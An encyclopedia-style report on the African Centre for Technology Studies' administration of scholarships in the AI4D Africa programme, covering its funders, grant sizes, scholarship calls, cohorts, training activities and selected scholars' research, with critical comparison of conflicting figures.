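# The African Centre for Technology Studies in the AI4D Africa Programme

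## What AI4D Africa was and what part ACTS had in it

Artificial Intelligence for Development in Africa (AI4D Africa) was a funding programme for research, training and policy work on artificial intelligence in African countries. The International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a Canadian Crown corporation that funds research in developing countries, launched it in December 2020 with the Swedish International Development Cooperation Agency (Sida). The African Centre for Technology Studies (ACTS), a research organisation in Nairobi, ran the programme's scholarships for doctoral students and early career academics. A larger second phase, funded mostly by Britain, began in 2024, and ACTS also works in it.

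### ACTS and its mandate

Calestous Juma, a Kenyan scholar of science and technology policy, founded ACTS in 1988. He later used it as a case study in a seminar. The Belfer Center's notice for the seminar, *Knowledge and Agricultural Development in Africa*, gives the centre's purpose as doing policy research, promoting training and spreading information about technological innovation, with particular emphasis on agriculture.

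ACTS is an intergovernmental organisation. According to its profile on the events site b2match, *African Centre for Technology Studies*, it has international status and works in Kenya under a host agreement with the government. The profile lists representation from Ghana (which holds the chair), Ethiopia, Malawi, Côte d'Ivoire, Sweden, the United Kingdom and three African regional bodies. Sweden and the United Kingdom are also the two countries that funded AI4D with Canada.

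Article 3 of the ACTS charter empowers the organisation to build capacity, conduct research, advise governments and disseminate information on the policy side of science and technology. More specifically, ACTS is to follow, assess and forecast international trends in technology and give African and other developing-country governments policy options in response. Artificial intelligence falls easily within that task, but the record ACTS claims is in patent legislation in Kenya, standards for environmental impact assessment in Eastern and Southern Africa, biofuels policy, biosafety and adaptation to climate change. ACTS came to AI4D Africa as a policy institute with experience of capacity building, and the job it took on was largely administrative.

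### The programme's aims, money and dates

IDRC published a white paper with a research agenda for ethical AI in the global South two years before the programme's launch, according to the timeline on AI4D's *About* page. The programme opened with a webinar on 7 December 2020. AI4D's invitation called it a soft launch and listed IDRC's president, Jean Lebel, and Sida's director-general, Carin Jämtin, as speakers. The funders had already invited applications by then. Research Professional News had reported a call for two policy centres, worth up to CAD 1.5 million each, with a deadline of 4 November. The call for an organisation to run the scholarships closed the day after the webinar.

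AI4D Africa had a budget of CAD 20 million. Sida paid its share to IDRC, which made the grants. Openaid, Sweden's public aid database, lists IDRC as the recipient. It shows SEK 68.6 million under one research strategy as 62 per cent of the Swedish contribution, which implies a Swedish total of about SEK 110 million.

IDRC and Sida set three objectives, which they listed in an AI4D advertisement for a research post in IDRC's Nairobi office. They wanted to help African innovators develop and scale AI tools for development problems, increase the evidence behind AI policy and regulation from the subnational to the regional level, and build the talent to design and deploy AI tools locally.

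All of this was meant to promote "responsible AI", a phrase that recurs in nearly every programme document. IDRC's *Artificial Intelligence for Development* applies the term to the whole life of an AI system, from design to use, and requires the system to be "safe, inclusive, rights-based and sustainable". A 2023 IDRC announcement had "ethical, inclusive and sustainable", and a later programme leaflet combines the two versions. The phrase reflects IDRC's worries about AI that deepens inequality and bias, threatens jobs or makes it easier for governments to spy on people. The definition also created obligations for grantees, such as requiring those who ran the scholarships to give at least half of them to women and ensure that the research followed ethics protocols.

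Sources differ on how long the programme lasted. Early documents, including the advertisement for the Nairobi post and the report in Research Professional News, describe a four-year programme. IDRC now calls it a five-year partnership and dates it 2020–2025. The most likely explanation is an extension, since the budget is CAD 20 million in both accounts.

### Three pillars and their grantees

IDRC organised the work in three pillars and selected partners for each through competitive calls. The following list comes from IDRC's articles introducing those partners: *Meet the AI4D Africa partners leading policy research*, *Meet the AI4D Africa partners leading innovation research* and *Meet the AI4D Africa partners leading talent development*.

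| Pillar | Lead organisation | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Policy research | Research ICT Africa (South Africa) | Policy think tank for Southern Africa; African Observatory on Responsible AI |
| Policy research | CIPIT, Strathmore University (Kenya) | Policy research for Eastern Africa |
| Policy research | Niyel (Senegal) | Network of French-speaking policy researchers |
| Policy research | AUDA-NEPAD, the African Union's development agency | Model AI policy for African governments |
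| Innovation | WASCAL (Ghana) | Climate action network |
| Innovation | African Technology Policy Studies Network | Agriculture and food network |
| Innovation | University of Lagos (Nigeria) | Education network |
| Innovation | Infectious Diseases Institute, Makerere University (Uganda) | Sexual, reproductive and maternal health network |
| Innovation | IPAR (Senegal) | Gender equality and inclusion network |
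| Innovation | Villgro Africa | Small grants and mentoring for entrepreneurs |
| Innovation | Data Science Africa and Deep Learning Indaba | Awards for junior researchers |
| Talent | University of Dodoma with the Nelson Mandela African Institution (Tanzania) | University AI lab for English-speaking Africa |
| Talent | CITADEL (Burkina Faso) | University AI lab for French-speaking Africa |
| Talent | Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology (Ghana) | Responsible AI Lab |
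| Talent | ACTS (Kenya) | Scholarships |

ACTS therefore belonged to the talent pillar, along with three university laboratories. The labs were meant to strengthen research and teaching at particular institutions, while the scholarships funded individuals at public universities across the continent.

ACTS is a policy institute in Nairobi, but it did not run the programme's policy hub in Kenya. The grant for the hub went to the Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law (CIPIT) at Strathmore University, with Isaac Rutenberg as principal investigator, according to AI4D's *Developing responsible artificial intelligence in Africa*. CIPIT still has the role and has operated the East African AI Policy Hub since June 2025. Through the hub, it works with the Kenyan judiciary on rules for using AI in the courts.

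IDRC and the programme's website have published the value of several grants. The largest of these, CAD 1,247,800, went to Research ICT Africa's policy centre, according to AI4D's *Just AI Center* entry. The agriculture network received CAD 1,200,563 over 36 months, according to IDRC's *Artificial intelligence for agriculture and food systems innovation research network*, and the Tanzanian lab received CAD 1,008,000, according to AI4D's *Capacity strengthening in responsible artificial intelligence (AI) research in Africa*. Smaller grants went to the entrepreneurs' scheme (CAD 673,269, in IDRC's *Catalyzing an ecosystem of AI for development-oriented entrepreneurs and innovators*), the Ghanaian lab, which also had German co-funding (CAD 550,800, in IDRC's *Responsible artificial intelligence lab*), and the African Union's agency (CAD 342,800, according to AI4D).

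IDRC and Sida offered a single host CAD 3.1 million over three years for the scholarships, about two and a half times the grant to Research ICT Africa and roughly 15 per cent of the whole budget. That figure comes from the call, and the contract with ACTS may have been for a different amount. If the amount was close, ACTS handled more of the programme's money than any of these six grantees, most of it presumably meant for scholars.

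### Managing the programme and implementing a project

The clearest account of the scholarship host's duties is in the call that AI4D (2020) published on 9 November. IDRC and Sida were looking for a "program and financial manager for the AI4D Scholarships program". The host would design and advertise the competitions, recruit an expert committee to help choose among the applicants, pay the scholars, organise training and networking for them, and monitor the results. It would also report to IDRC, submit regular financial reports, and make sure that the scholars followed IDRC's open access policy.

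IDRC managed AI4D Africa. It ran the calls that chose the grantees, held the budget and received the reports. It did part of this work in Nairobi, where it has an office and advertised a research post whose holder would help develop and manage the programme. ACTS managed one project within the programme and had real discretion over it. The project's entry on the programme site, *Strengthening capacity for Africa's next generation of responsible Artificial Intelligence leaders*, describes ACTS as supporting "the administration and execution" of two scholarship schemes and mentions no wider duties.

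ACTS's *Expanding the boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Africa*, an article made up mostly of testimonials from scholars, says, however, that AI4D Africa "is implemented by ACTS as the lead partner". Read literally, that would put ACTS above the policy hubs, innovation networks and university labs, but these all won their own grants from IDRC in separate competitions, and there is no sign that any of them answered to ACTS. The phrase does make sense for the scholarship project alone, where ACTS led a group of partners that included universities in Ghana, Senegal, Mozambique and Sweden. ACTS's *Research and Application of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Africa* (2023), a compendium of the scholars' projects, says more carefully that ACTS "is implementing" the AI4D Africa scholarship project. The testimonials article seems to have left out the word "scholarship".

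The partner lists could mislead in a similar way. ACTS's *Artificial Intelligence for Development (AI4D) Africa Scholarship Programme* lists Research ICT Africa as a partner, but Research ICT Africa ran its policy centre and the observatory under its own agreements with IDRC.

Other organisations besides ACTS also passed IDRC's money on. Each of the five innovation networks had a hub that held its own competition and funded the winners. The climate hub was to support eight to ten research projects and as many master's students, and Villgro Africa picked 11 ventures for its small grants. ACTS played roughly the same role for doctoral students and young academics as these hubs did for innovators.

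One of those hubs, the African Technology Policy Studies Network (ATPS), is easy to confuse with ACTS because their acronyms use nearly the same letters and both work on technology policy. ATPS led the agriculture network under its executive director, Nicholas Ozor, and describes itself as that network's managing organisation. IDRC's article places ATPS in Nigeria, but ATPS gives its address as Nairobi in *Enhancing Africa's agriculture and food systems* (2025), a journal article about the network. ACTS also has its offices in Nairobi, on the campus of the insect research centre icipe, which was one of ATPS's partners in the network. ACTS and ATPS are separate organisations with separate grants. Several ACTS scholars worked on crops and plant disease, but that research belongs to the talent pillar, while the agriculture network's projects belong to ATPS and the innovation pillar.

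### The change of funders in 2024

In November 2023, around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, IDRC announced a new phase with the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO). IDRC's *Combining forces for a new phase of AI for development* valued the partnership at nearly CAD 70 million, of which IDRC would pay CAD 11.2 million. Larger figures from the same week, CAD 130 million in IDRC's announcement and £80 million in a UK government press release, include money from a wider group of funders, among them the Gates Foundation and the American aid agency USAID. In 2024 the British and Canadian governments added £20 million, or CAD 35 million, to extend the programme to the Indo-Pacific. This brought the total to more than CAD 100 million, at least five times the size of AI4D Africa.

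Most of this money is British. FCDO's *Annual Review* (2025) puts the total at £63.6 million from April 2024 to March 2029, of which FCDO provides £53 million. IDRC provides the rest and still manages the grants. The money paid more for expanding the programme than for changing its direction. FCDO counted 12 university labs in 11 African countries, up from three labs in the first phase, while the three policy hubs continued the work they had begun under Sida. Of the 34 projects that entered the portfolio in the first year, 15 were carried over from AI4D Africa. ACTS also stayed on, with a grant to set up a mentoring lab for innovators. IDRC's *Lab for the Ethics, Policy and Scaling of Responsible AI (LEPSAI)* puts the grant at CAD 1,977,900.

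Sources differ on Sida's role after 2024. FCDO's review mentions Sweden only as a funder of the first phase, and an AI4D page on the second phase names only IDRC and FCDO. AI4D's *About* page, however, credits Sida with "additional funding" for the second phase, without giving an amount. A leaflet, AI4D's *Artificial Intelligence for Development*, lists both Sida and USAID among the core funders. It is probably out of date on USAID, whose involvement FCDO was describing in the past tense by April 2025. Sweden probably still contributes, but much less than Britain.

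This history explains the contradictory credits on ACTS's website. One page describes a three-year scholarship project funded by IDRC and Sida. Another, *AI4D Africa Programme*, repeats most of the text and the whole list of partners, but describes a two-year project funded by IDRC and FCDO. ACTS seems to have reused the old description when the second phase began, changing the funder and the length. ACTS did have a new scholarship project by then. Its *AI4D Innovation Pillar project* started in July 2024, with funding from IDRC and FCDO and a planned intake of 20 women and people with disabilities.

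IDRC and Sida funded the original scholars. ACTS's 2023 compendium names them as the funders, and FCDO's programme did not start until April 2024. When ACTS launched an AI institute in July 2025, it thanked all three funders together (Onyeagoro, 2025), and by then all three had paid for its work on AI.

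## The scholarships funded by IDRC and Sida

When ACTS took on the scholarships, very few African universities offered a master's degree or doctorate in AI or machine learning. Most offered related computing degrees, and ACTS thought their departments had some potential to supervise doctoral work on AI. The scheme therefore funded existing departments in the hope that they would later offer their own AI degrees.

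Students were also short of money. Jennifer Batamuliza, who took a doctorate in data science at the University of Rwanda, could not fund her research project herself. Mahadia Tunga, then a doctoral student at the University of Dar es Salaam, used her award to access professional courses abroad that were not available in Tanzania. Both testimonials come from ACTS's *Annual Report, 2022*, and ACTS had good reason to choose favourable ones. But the calls for applications, which offered money for fees and research costs, also suggest that students needed funding.

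Tom Ogada, ACTS's executive director and the project's leader, estimated that Africa needed at least 5,000 doctoral scholars in AI and machine learning within five years (Ruwoko, *5,000 PhD scholars to meet Africa's growing AI needs*). The scholarships would reach a few dozen people. At best they could train some of the future supervisors of the rest, which helps explain why ACTS funded young lecturers as well as students.

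AI4D lists three specific objectives for the project. ACTS was to strengthen young researchers' ability to do good work linking AI with the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. It was to help public universities support research in responsible AI across disciplines, particularly in low- and lower-middle-income countries. It was also to bring more varied perspectives into the field by improving the gender balance and involving more French speakers. The objectives do not include Portuguese speakers, although ACTS included them in its calls.

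### The first call, March to May 2021

ACTS opened the first call on 31 March 2021 and closed it on 3 May. Applicants had to be nationals or permanent residents of a country in sub-Saharan Africa. Their research had to be in AI, fall within a scientific or technical discipline, and address one of the Sustainable Development Goals. The scholarship listing site Mladiinfo (2021) reposted the call with its budgets. *Apply Now* (Vota, 2021) summarised the call on the development technology site ICTworks and added up the planned awards. Together they give the following plan, with amounts in US dollars.

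| Award | Who could apply | Planned | Maximum | Duration | What the money covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered PhD students | Doctoral students in AI who had finished their coursework and research proposal | 8 | $27,000 | 2 years | Tuition $4,000; research $17,000; supervisor's travel $6,000 |
| Women and students from low-income countries | Graduates with a relevant master's degree who wanted to take a doctorate in another African country | 8 | $45,500 | 30 months | Tuition $6,000; living allowance $15,000; flights $1,500; research $17,000; supervisor's travel $6,000 |
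| Early career academics | Researchers three to five years past the doctorate who could supervise students | 8 | $68,000 | 2 years | Tuition for one PhD and two master's students $8,000; research $25,000; equipment $30,000; travel $5,000 |
| Postdoctoral researchers | Women and people from disadvantaged countries, no more than two years past the doctorate | 4 | $63,000 | 2 years | Tuition for four master's students $8,000; research $20,000; equipment $30,000; travel $5,000 |
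| Senior scholars | Senior lecturers and above, at least five years past the doctorate | 8 | $45,500 | 2 years | One doctoral student, on the same budget as the awards for women and students from low-income countries |

The number of early career academics is uncertain. Mladiinfo's copy of the call lists four, but Vota and ACTS's *About AI4D Africa* both list eight, which is more likely to have been the plan.

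ACTS called the award for registered students a partial scholarship. It covered fees, research and the supervisor's travel, but not the largest cost of a doctorate, which is living for several years without a full salary. It therefore suited students who already had a university post or other income. Students who went abroad for their doctorate were to receive $500 a month for 30 months and two return flights.

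The senior scholars' awards probably overlapped with the others. Each professor would take on a doctoral student from the shortlist of women and students from low-income countries, and the student's budget is the same, item by item, under both headings. Vota's total of about $1.7 million counts this money twice. Counting each student once gives a total of about $1.4 million.

The early career awards were the largest because each paid for a small research group. Nearly half of the $68,000 was for equipment, and the academic had to recruit three students. ACTS added the postdoctoral posts because it expected to have trouble finding women with enough experience for the early career awards. The call lists two master's students per postdoctoral researcher in its description but four in its budget. ACTS used four in its later descriptions.

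### Rules on women, languages and regions

Four of the eight awards for registered students were for women. In its web notice, *Launch of AI4D Africa Scholarship Programme*, ACTS allocated two of those eight awards to each of the four regions of sub-Saharan Africa. Of the eight awards for study abroad, four were for women, one per region, and four were for students from low-income countries.

ACTS was less exact about how the scholarships would be divided by language. In the version of the call on the University of Nairobi's website, *AI4D Scholarships Enhancing Doctoral Training in Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning*, it promised to "strive to achieve uniform distribution" across English-, French- and Portuguese-speaking countries. It also made responsible AI compulsory for every project.

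The call also stated that ACTS would choose registered students purely on the quality of the candidates and their proposals. This is hard to reconcile with fixing places by gender and region, since ACTS could then use quality only to choose among candidates within each group.

The first call does not seem to have attracted enough French and Portuguese speakers. ACTS advertised it to them again from 19 May to 7 June 2021, according to its flier *Launch of AI4D Africa Scholarship Programme* (2021). ACTS then excluded most of English-speaking Africa from the second call.

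### The second call, January to February 2022

The second call ran from 7 January to 17 February 2022. The ACTS flier, *AI4D Africa PhD & Post-Doctoral Scholarships*, listed 20 eligible countries, including Angola, Benin, Senegal and Togo, nearly all of them French- or Portuguese-speaking. Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Ethiopia were not on the list. Doctoral applicants also had to know French or Portuguese well enough to study in it, according to the listings site Opportunities for Africans.

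ACTS kept three of the five awards: those for registered doctoral students, early career academics and postdoctoral researchers. The maximum amounts and the two-year duration stayed the same, but ACTS no longer said how many awards it planned. It also opened the postdoctoral posts to men from any eligible country. ACTS dropped the separate awards for women and students from low-income countries, and those for senior scholars. It had always meant to offer the awards for study abroad only once, and the new country list directed much of the remaining money to low-income countries anyway.

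### Selection and cohorts

ACTS mentions only a "rigorous selection and evaluation process" in its launch flier and does not give the number of applicants or name the members of the expert committee that IDRC had required.

By the formal launch on 31 August 2021, ACTS had chosen a first cohort of ten. The Kenyan newspaper The Standard reported that they came from Kenya, Tanzania, Ethiopia, Uganda, Botswana, Zambia, South Africa, Senegal, Benin and Rwanda. None of these countries is Portuguese-speaking, although the second round of advertising had closed in June.

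ACTS lists the nine members of the second cohort in *The 2nd cohort of AI4D Africa scholars onboarded*. Five were doctoral students and four already held doctorates. Three worked at the University of Yaoundé in Cameroon, and the others at universities in Mozambique, Chad, Niger, Nigeria, Benin and Cape Verde. Nigeria and Cape Verde were not on the list of eligible countries. Eligibility depended on applicants' nationality or residence, not where they worked, so the two scholars at universities in those countries may still have qualified, or ACTS may have relaxed the list.

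If the 30 awards had been split evenly among the three language groups, Portuguese-speaking countries would have received about ten. Mozambique and Cape Verde account for two in the second cohort, and ACTS is unlikely to have awarded the other eight in the first.

The announcement of the second cohort gives a total of 30 scholars, "including 16 who joined in the first cohort". Only nine joined in the second, which leaves five unexplained. The 2022 annual report mentions progress reports from 15 doctoral students and six postdoctoral researchers, presumably the 21 people who had joined before the second cohort. Adding the nine newcomers gives 20 doctoral students and ten academics, which matches ACTS's 2023 compendium, where each of 30 research projects has a separate entry. The total of 30 is reliable, but the size of the first cohort is not. The missing five may have held the awards for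 study abroad, since ACTS planned to admit those students as a separate cohort.

### What the partners did

ACTS drew on its partners mainly for short online courses. Its poster for the first call, *AI4D PhD & Post-Doctoral Scholarship Program 2021-2024*, lists five of them. Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana, which already had a master's degree in intellectual property, would teach intellectual property and AI. The University of California would teach ethics, Linköping University in Sweden would teach responsible development and deployment, and South Africa's Human Sciences Research Council (HSRC) would teach gender. ACTS itself would teach a course on using AI research to influence policy.

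The Institute for Humanities in Africa (HUMA) at the University of Cape Town was a partner from the start, but the poster listed no course for it. ACTS later assigned it a course on AI ethics in an African context, and the University of California's course became the global counterpart. The flier for the second call lists a planned course on AI for business by the Catholic University of Central Africa, but the compendium does not include it.

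Cheikh Anta Diop University in Senegal and Eduardo Mondlane University in Mozambique appear on nearly every partner list, but without a course or other defined task. Both had researchers in the scheme. Doudou Dione published with colleagues at Cheikh Anta Diop, and Sosdito Mananze of Eduardo Mondlane joined in the second cohort. The universities may have been included as much to reach French and Portuguese speakers as to teach.

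The compendium lists HSRC among the partners, while the project page has Research ICT Africa in its place, most likely because one researcher changed jobs and ACTS did not update its lists consistently. HSRC's *ACTS*, a project entry, names Rachel Adams as the leader of HSRC's part in the scholarships. Adams worked at HSRC until 2021 and then moved to Research ICT Africa, according to a profile in The Conversation. The gender course seems to have moved with her, since ACTS had assigned it to HSRC but the compendium credits Research ICT Africa with developing and delivering it. Research ICT Africa thus had a small part in the scholarships besides its policy work.

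### Training, mentoring and equipment

In the compendium, ACTS reports five short courses in 2022 but describes six. It describes three as finished (gender, global ethics and responsible development) and the other three as still to come. The courses were mainly for doctoral students and early career academics, but supervisors could join.

ACTS also planned quarterly seminars, annual workshops, mentoring, regional conferences and a PhD academy. The best documented of these is the December 2022 academy, a summer school in Mombasa. More than 75 students, supervisors and partners from 22 universities in 18 countries attended, according to ACTS's *AI4D Africa project holds Summer School in Mombasa*. The school covered the subjects of the short courses as well as machine learning skills, fundraising and commercialising research, including how to judge whether an idea was new and useful enough to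 patent. The Standard's *Kenya hosts forum seeking to raise Africa's stake in academic research* lists experts from Kwame Nkrumah University among the facilitators.

Supervisors received more attention than in an ordinary scholarship scheme. They met in Nairobi in October 2022 to compare experiences and discuss, among other things, how to help students account for their grants. ACTS also let supervisors convene national workshops, where students had to present papers, and manage the workshop budgets. ACTS expected this to give supervisors a stake in the project and speed up their students' degrees. Eleven workshops had taken place by the time of the compendium.

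In December 2023 the universities of Addis Ababa and Bahir Dar held a scientific conference with ACTS in Addis Ababa. One supervisor attended with students on the scheme and described the conference in *AI4D Africa Scientific Conference in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia* (2023).

The equipment money could pay for databases and for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which researchers train most AI models. The equipment was meant to remain in use after the scholars' own projects ended, and departments were to share it with other postgraduates and final-year undergraduates. At $30,000 each, ten academics would have had at most $300,000 for equipment. ACTS has described the purpose of this spending in detail, but the compendium does not list what the universities bought.

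ACTS's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) gives larger totals: ten short courses on AI and machine learning, more than ten national workshops, and support for over 70 master's and doctoral students. The student figure covers two of ACTS's programmes, so it is not a count of AI4D scholars.

### Planned and delivered awards

ACTS and IDRC disagree about how many people the scheme supported. The "planned" column below leaves out the senior scholars to avoid counting their students twice.

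| | Planned in 2021 | Delivered, according to ACTS | Delivered, according to IDRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD students with their own awards | 16 | 20 | 27 (may include others) |
| Early career academics and postdoctoral researchers | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| PhD students working under them | 8 | 4 | No separate figure |
| Master's students working under them | 32 | 19 | No separate figure |

By its own count, ACTS supported 20 doctoral students, four more than planned, and ten academics, two fewer than planned. Half of each group were women, which exactly met its target. The academics were to bring in 40 students but brought in 23. If each postdoctoral researcher had only two master's students, as in one part of the call, the planned number would be 32.

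IDRC reports 27 doctoral students and four early career academics. The second figure may differ from ACTS's because ACTS counts postdoctoral researchers as early career academics. Under the plan, only academics who were not postdoctoral researchers could bring in a doctoral student. The four doctoral students brought in this way suggest that ACTS's count consists of four early career academics and six postdoctoral researchers, whom IDRC may have left out. The doctoral figures are harder to reconcile, because ACTS's 20 award holders and the four students working under academics total only 24. IDRC may have counted later recruits or used a planning figure. ACTS's numbers are better supported because it names the scholars and their projects.

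Based on the published maximum amounts, IDRC's 31 awards could have cost at most about $1.5 million. This assumes that each of the 27 doctoral students had a separate award of the larger type, at $45,500, for a total of $1,228,500. The four early career academics, at $68,000 each, add $272,000. If all the students had the $27,000 award instead, the total falls to about $1 million. Using the larger student award, the same method gives a maximum of about $1.6 million for ACTS's 20 students and ten academics.

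The CAD 3.1 million offered to the host was worth roughly US$2.5 million at the 2021 exchange rate. On either count, the awards would have used less than two thirds of this, leaving at least US$900,000 for courses, events, partners and administration. The actual division could be quite different, because IDRC's article on the talent pillar does not state the value of the ACTS grant and some scholars may have received less than the maximum.

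### Dates and completed doctorates

The ACTS project page gives September 2022 as the start date, which cannot be right for the project as a whole, because both calls had closed by then and the formal launch had taken place a year earlier. The page also places the scholarships under ACTS's AI institute, which ACTS launched only in 2025, so the page was evidently written or revised in 2025 or later. The poster for the first call gives the project dates as 2021–2024, which fits the three-year project that ACTS describes elsewhere.

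In the 2022 annual report, ACTS explains that six postdoctoral researchers had not yet submitted progress reports because it had paid them late. Five reported later in the year. ACTS sent IDRC three progress reports on the scholarships in 2022, but no final report appears to be public.

Batamuliza was the first scholar to graduate, in 2022. Tunga graduated next and became executive director of the Tanzania Data Lab in May 2023. They are the only two of the 20 doctoral students whose graduation ACTS records in the compendium. Both finished quickly because the scheme took students who had already completed their coursework and proposals, so they had done much of the work for their degrees before the award. Two years of funding from 2022 would have taken the second cohort into 2024, after ACTS had published its count.

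## What the scholars researched

Nearly half of the scholars worked on farming. Of the 30 projects in the compendium that ACTS published in 2023, 13 concern crops, livestock or farmers' access to credit. The table sorts the projects by main subject and type of award.

| Field | Doctoral students | Early career academics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Health | 7 | 0 | 7 |
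| Climate, environment and energy | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Telecommunications and computing | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Education, aid and language | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 10 | 30 |

ACTS lists the scholars under 17 countries. Tanzania had five; Benin, Cameroon and Rwanda had three each; and Ethiopia, Kenya and Senegal had two each. The other ten had one each. Four of the five Tanzanian scholars were at the Nelson Mandela African Institution, which also helped run one of AI4D's university labs. Eleven projects were in mainly French-speaking countries and two were in Portuguese-speaking ones, although ACTS had said it would strive for an even split.

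Most entries in the compendium describe what the scholar planned to do and give no results. At the back, ACTS lists 14 papers by nine of the scholars, including one preprint awaiting peer review. Some papers closely match the plans. Brian Halubanza of the University of Zambia, for example, proposed an early warning system for locusts and by July 2023 had a paper on a low-cost automated locust monitor. Others differ more from the plans. Ariane Houetohossou in Benin planned to detect stressed tomato plants with deep learning, but the listed paper is about the climate conditions associated with high tomato yields. Later papers give detailed results for two projects, one in Tanzania and one in Cape Verde.

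### Causes of death in Tanzania

About 70 per cent of deaths in Tanzania happen outside health facilities, according to Ifakara Health Institute's *Mortality Data* (2026), and health planners have long relied on data from only 10 to 15 per cent of the population. Where no doctor saw the patient, a trained interviewer can conduct a verbal autopsy by asking relatives about the person's symptoms and medical history. The Tanzanian version uses a World Health Organization (WHO) questionnaire with nearly 500 questions, and doctors read the answers and decide on a cause of death.

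Mahadia Tunga wanted to automate the doctors' part of verbal autopsy. ACTS's project summary, *Hybrid Data Analytic Model for Determining Cause of Death Using Verbal Autopsy*, proposed a method called naive Bayes. It learns how often each symptom accompanies each cause of death, then combines these probabilities as if the symptoms were unrelated, though they often are related. *Adaptive modelling approach for predicting causes of death* (Tunga, Chambua and Lungo, 2025) presents a Bayesian network, which can also represent links between symptoms.

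The data came from 2,509 deaths in the Iringa region. Two doctors had coded the cause of each death, and a third had settled any disagreement. The records contained 185 causes, too many for a model to learn from so few deaths, so the researchers kept four: HIV, tuberculosis, malaria and injury. They identified most injury deaths with a simple rule that counted anyone who died within seven days of an accident. They trained the model on 2,007 deaths and tested it on the other 502. For a second version, they created artificial training cases of HIV, tuberculosis and malaria by combining features of real ones, until each cause was as common in the data as the large group of deaths from other causes.

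Tunga and colleagues report 97 per cent accuracy for the model, higher than naive Bayes and another standard method achieved on the same data. But it identified only 28 per cent of malaria deaths, or 44 per cent with the artificial cases, because malaria shares its symptoms with many other illnesses.

The 97 per cent is probably an average over the categories, in which correctly ruling out a cause also counts as a success, rather than the share of deaths that the model assigned to the right cause. About 32 of the 502 test deaths were from malaria, and missing 72 per cent of those would alone bring that share down to about 95 per cent. The reported average sensitivity, 94 per cent, is probably closer to the true share. For comparison, a model that always answered "other" would be right almost two thirds of the time, because nearly two thirds of the training deaths were in that group. Nobody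 has yet tested the model outside Iringa.

ACTS has made much larger claims for this work. In a feature article, *How AI4D Africa Scholar is using AI to change reporting*, it said the model had led the Tanzanian government to change how it collects and reports mortality statistics. ACTS also expected that year's national report to combine the model's results with hospital certificates.

Tanzania's Ministry of Health gave a different account in *Causes of Deaths from Community Settings in Tanzania 2018–2021* (2024). It recommended InSilicoVA, an existing statistical program whose breakdown of causes agreed 83 per cent with the doctors'. That figure can't be compared with Tunga's 97 per cent, because InSilicoVA covers many more causes and the ministry was comparing each cause's share of all deaths. The ministry called a model with the same data and accuracy as Tunga's a prototype and put machine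 learning "on a farther horizon". It was still planning to try a WHO tool for combining verbal autopsies with hospital data.

Tunga contributed to the ministry's work. Tanzania's Ministry of Health thanked the University of Dar es Salaam team that he led. It also noted that only 209 of the questionnaire's 522 items were especially useful for predicting the cause, which could shorten interviews. But the 2025 paper describes connecting the model to the ministry's servers as a future possibility. As of December 2026, the ACTS AI Institute still features the article about government use on its website.

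### Crop pests in Cape Verde

Cape Verde had no database of its crop pests. In *Artificial Intelligence for agricultural pest detection in Cape Verde*, Sónia Semedo, an academic at the University of Cape Verde, proposed to build this database, monitor crops with AI and alert farmers in time to save the harvest.

Semedo, Teixeira and Brito published their results in June 2026 in *AI for Urban Resilience in Africa*. They ranked 42 pests by how many crops they attack and how important those crops are to the national diet and farm production. They then chose four for which they could find enough pictures: the fall armyworm, the green stink bug and two moths whose caterpillars eat crops. They have made their collection of 1,028 images public.

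Their model is a convolutional neural network, a type of program that learns to recognise simple visual patterns such as edges and textures and combines them into larger shapes. Training one from scratch takes far more than a thousand pictures, so the researchers started with MobileNetV2, a small network already trained on a large general collection of photographs. They left most of it unchanged and trained only a new final part to tell the four pests apart. They chose a small network because it runs quickly and suits places with cheap devices and little computing power.

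The model named the right pest in 194 of 206 test images, or 94.17 per cent. It recognised all 104 armyworms but only 88 per cent of the other three pests (90 of 102 images). The origin of the pictures also weakens the test, because the researchers photographed most of the armyworms and stink bugs on Cape Verdean farms but took every picture of the two moth species from the internet. The test therefore could not measure how well the model recognises those moths on a local farm, and the model may have learned to tell pests apart by differences between farm and internet photographs.

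Semedo and colleagues also built a web application. A farmer uploads a photograph and receives the name of the pest, with advice on biological and chemical control. The researchers tested it with users on a farm and found that it was easy to use, but they do not report how many people took part or whether it saved any crops. The application is a working prototype that does less than Semedo first proposed, because the farmer has to find the pest before photographing it. The project did include wider monitoring. The United Nations Development Programme's *Agricultural Transition Using the Internet of Things and Artificial Intelligence* describes sensors and drones as part of Semedo's work with IDRC and Sida money, in partnership with a local producers' association.

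The paper has an unusually clear link to the scholarship scheme, as it credits IDRC and Sida with funding the research and ACTS with managing the project.

### Water quality in Ethiopia and translation in Côte d'Ivoire

Elias Leggesse, a doctoral student at Bahir Dar University, studied Lake Tana in Ethiopia, where excess nutrients feed algae. Earlier researchers had sampled the water at irregular times and in different places, so it was hard to establish a trend. Leggesse used machine learning to estimate water quality from images taken by satellites, which pass over regularly. This works because algae and sediment change the light that a lake reflects. A model trained on places with both an image and a water sample can estimate water quality where nobody has taken a sample.

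ACTS lists two papers by Leggesse and colleagues on this method, both from 2023, and a third on flood risk in the city of Bahir Dar. The research therefore went beyond a proposal, although ACTS does not report any accuracy figures or say whether anyone uses the method to monitor the lake. The project's entry in the compendium mistakenly lists objectives about milk yields, copied from a Tanzanian dairy project.

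Ismaël Koné's project in Côte d'Ivoire was at an earlier stage. Koné, an early career academic, wanted to build translation and speech recognition for Dioula, a language also spoken in Burkina Faso, Mali and other West African countries. Most language technology works best in languages with huge amounts of digital text, and Dioula has little. Koné planned to create one dataset of matching sentences in Dioula, French and English to train translation models, and another of transcribed Dioula recordings to train speech recognition models. Koné aimed to produce "baseline" models, first versions for other researchers to improve on. ACTS lists no publications or results from the project.

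### What scholars said about the awards

Tunga's research required field visits, permits and meetings with ministry officials, and Tunga told ACTS that the award helped with the cost and credibility of the work. Tunga also credited the award with making it possible to finish the doctorate in "3 years or less".

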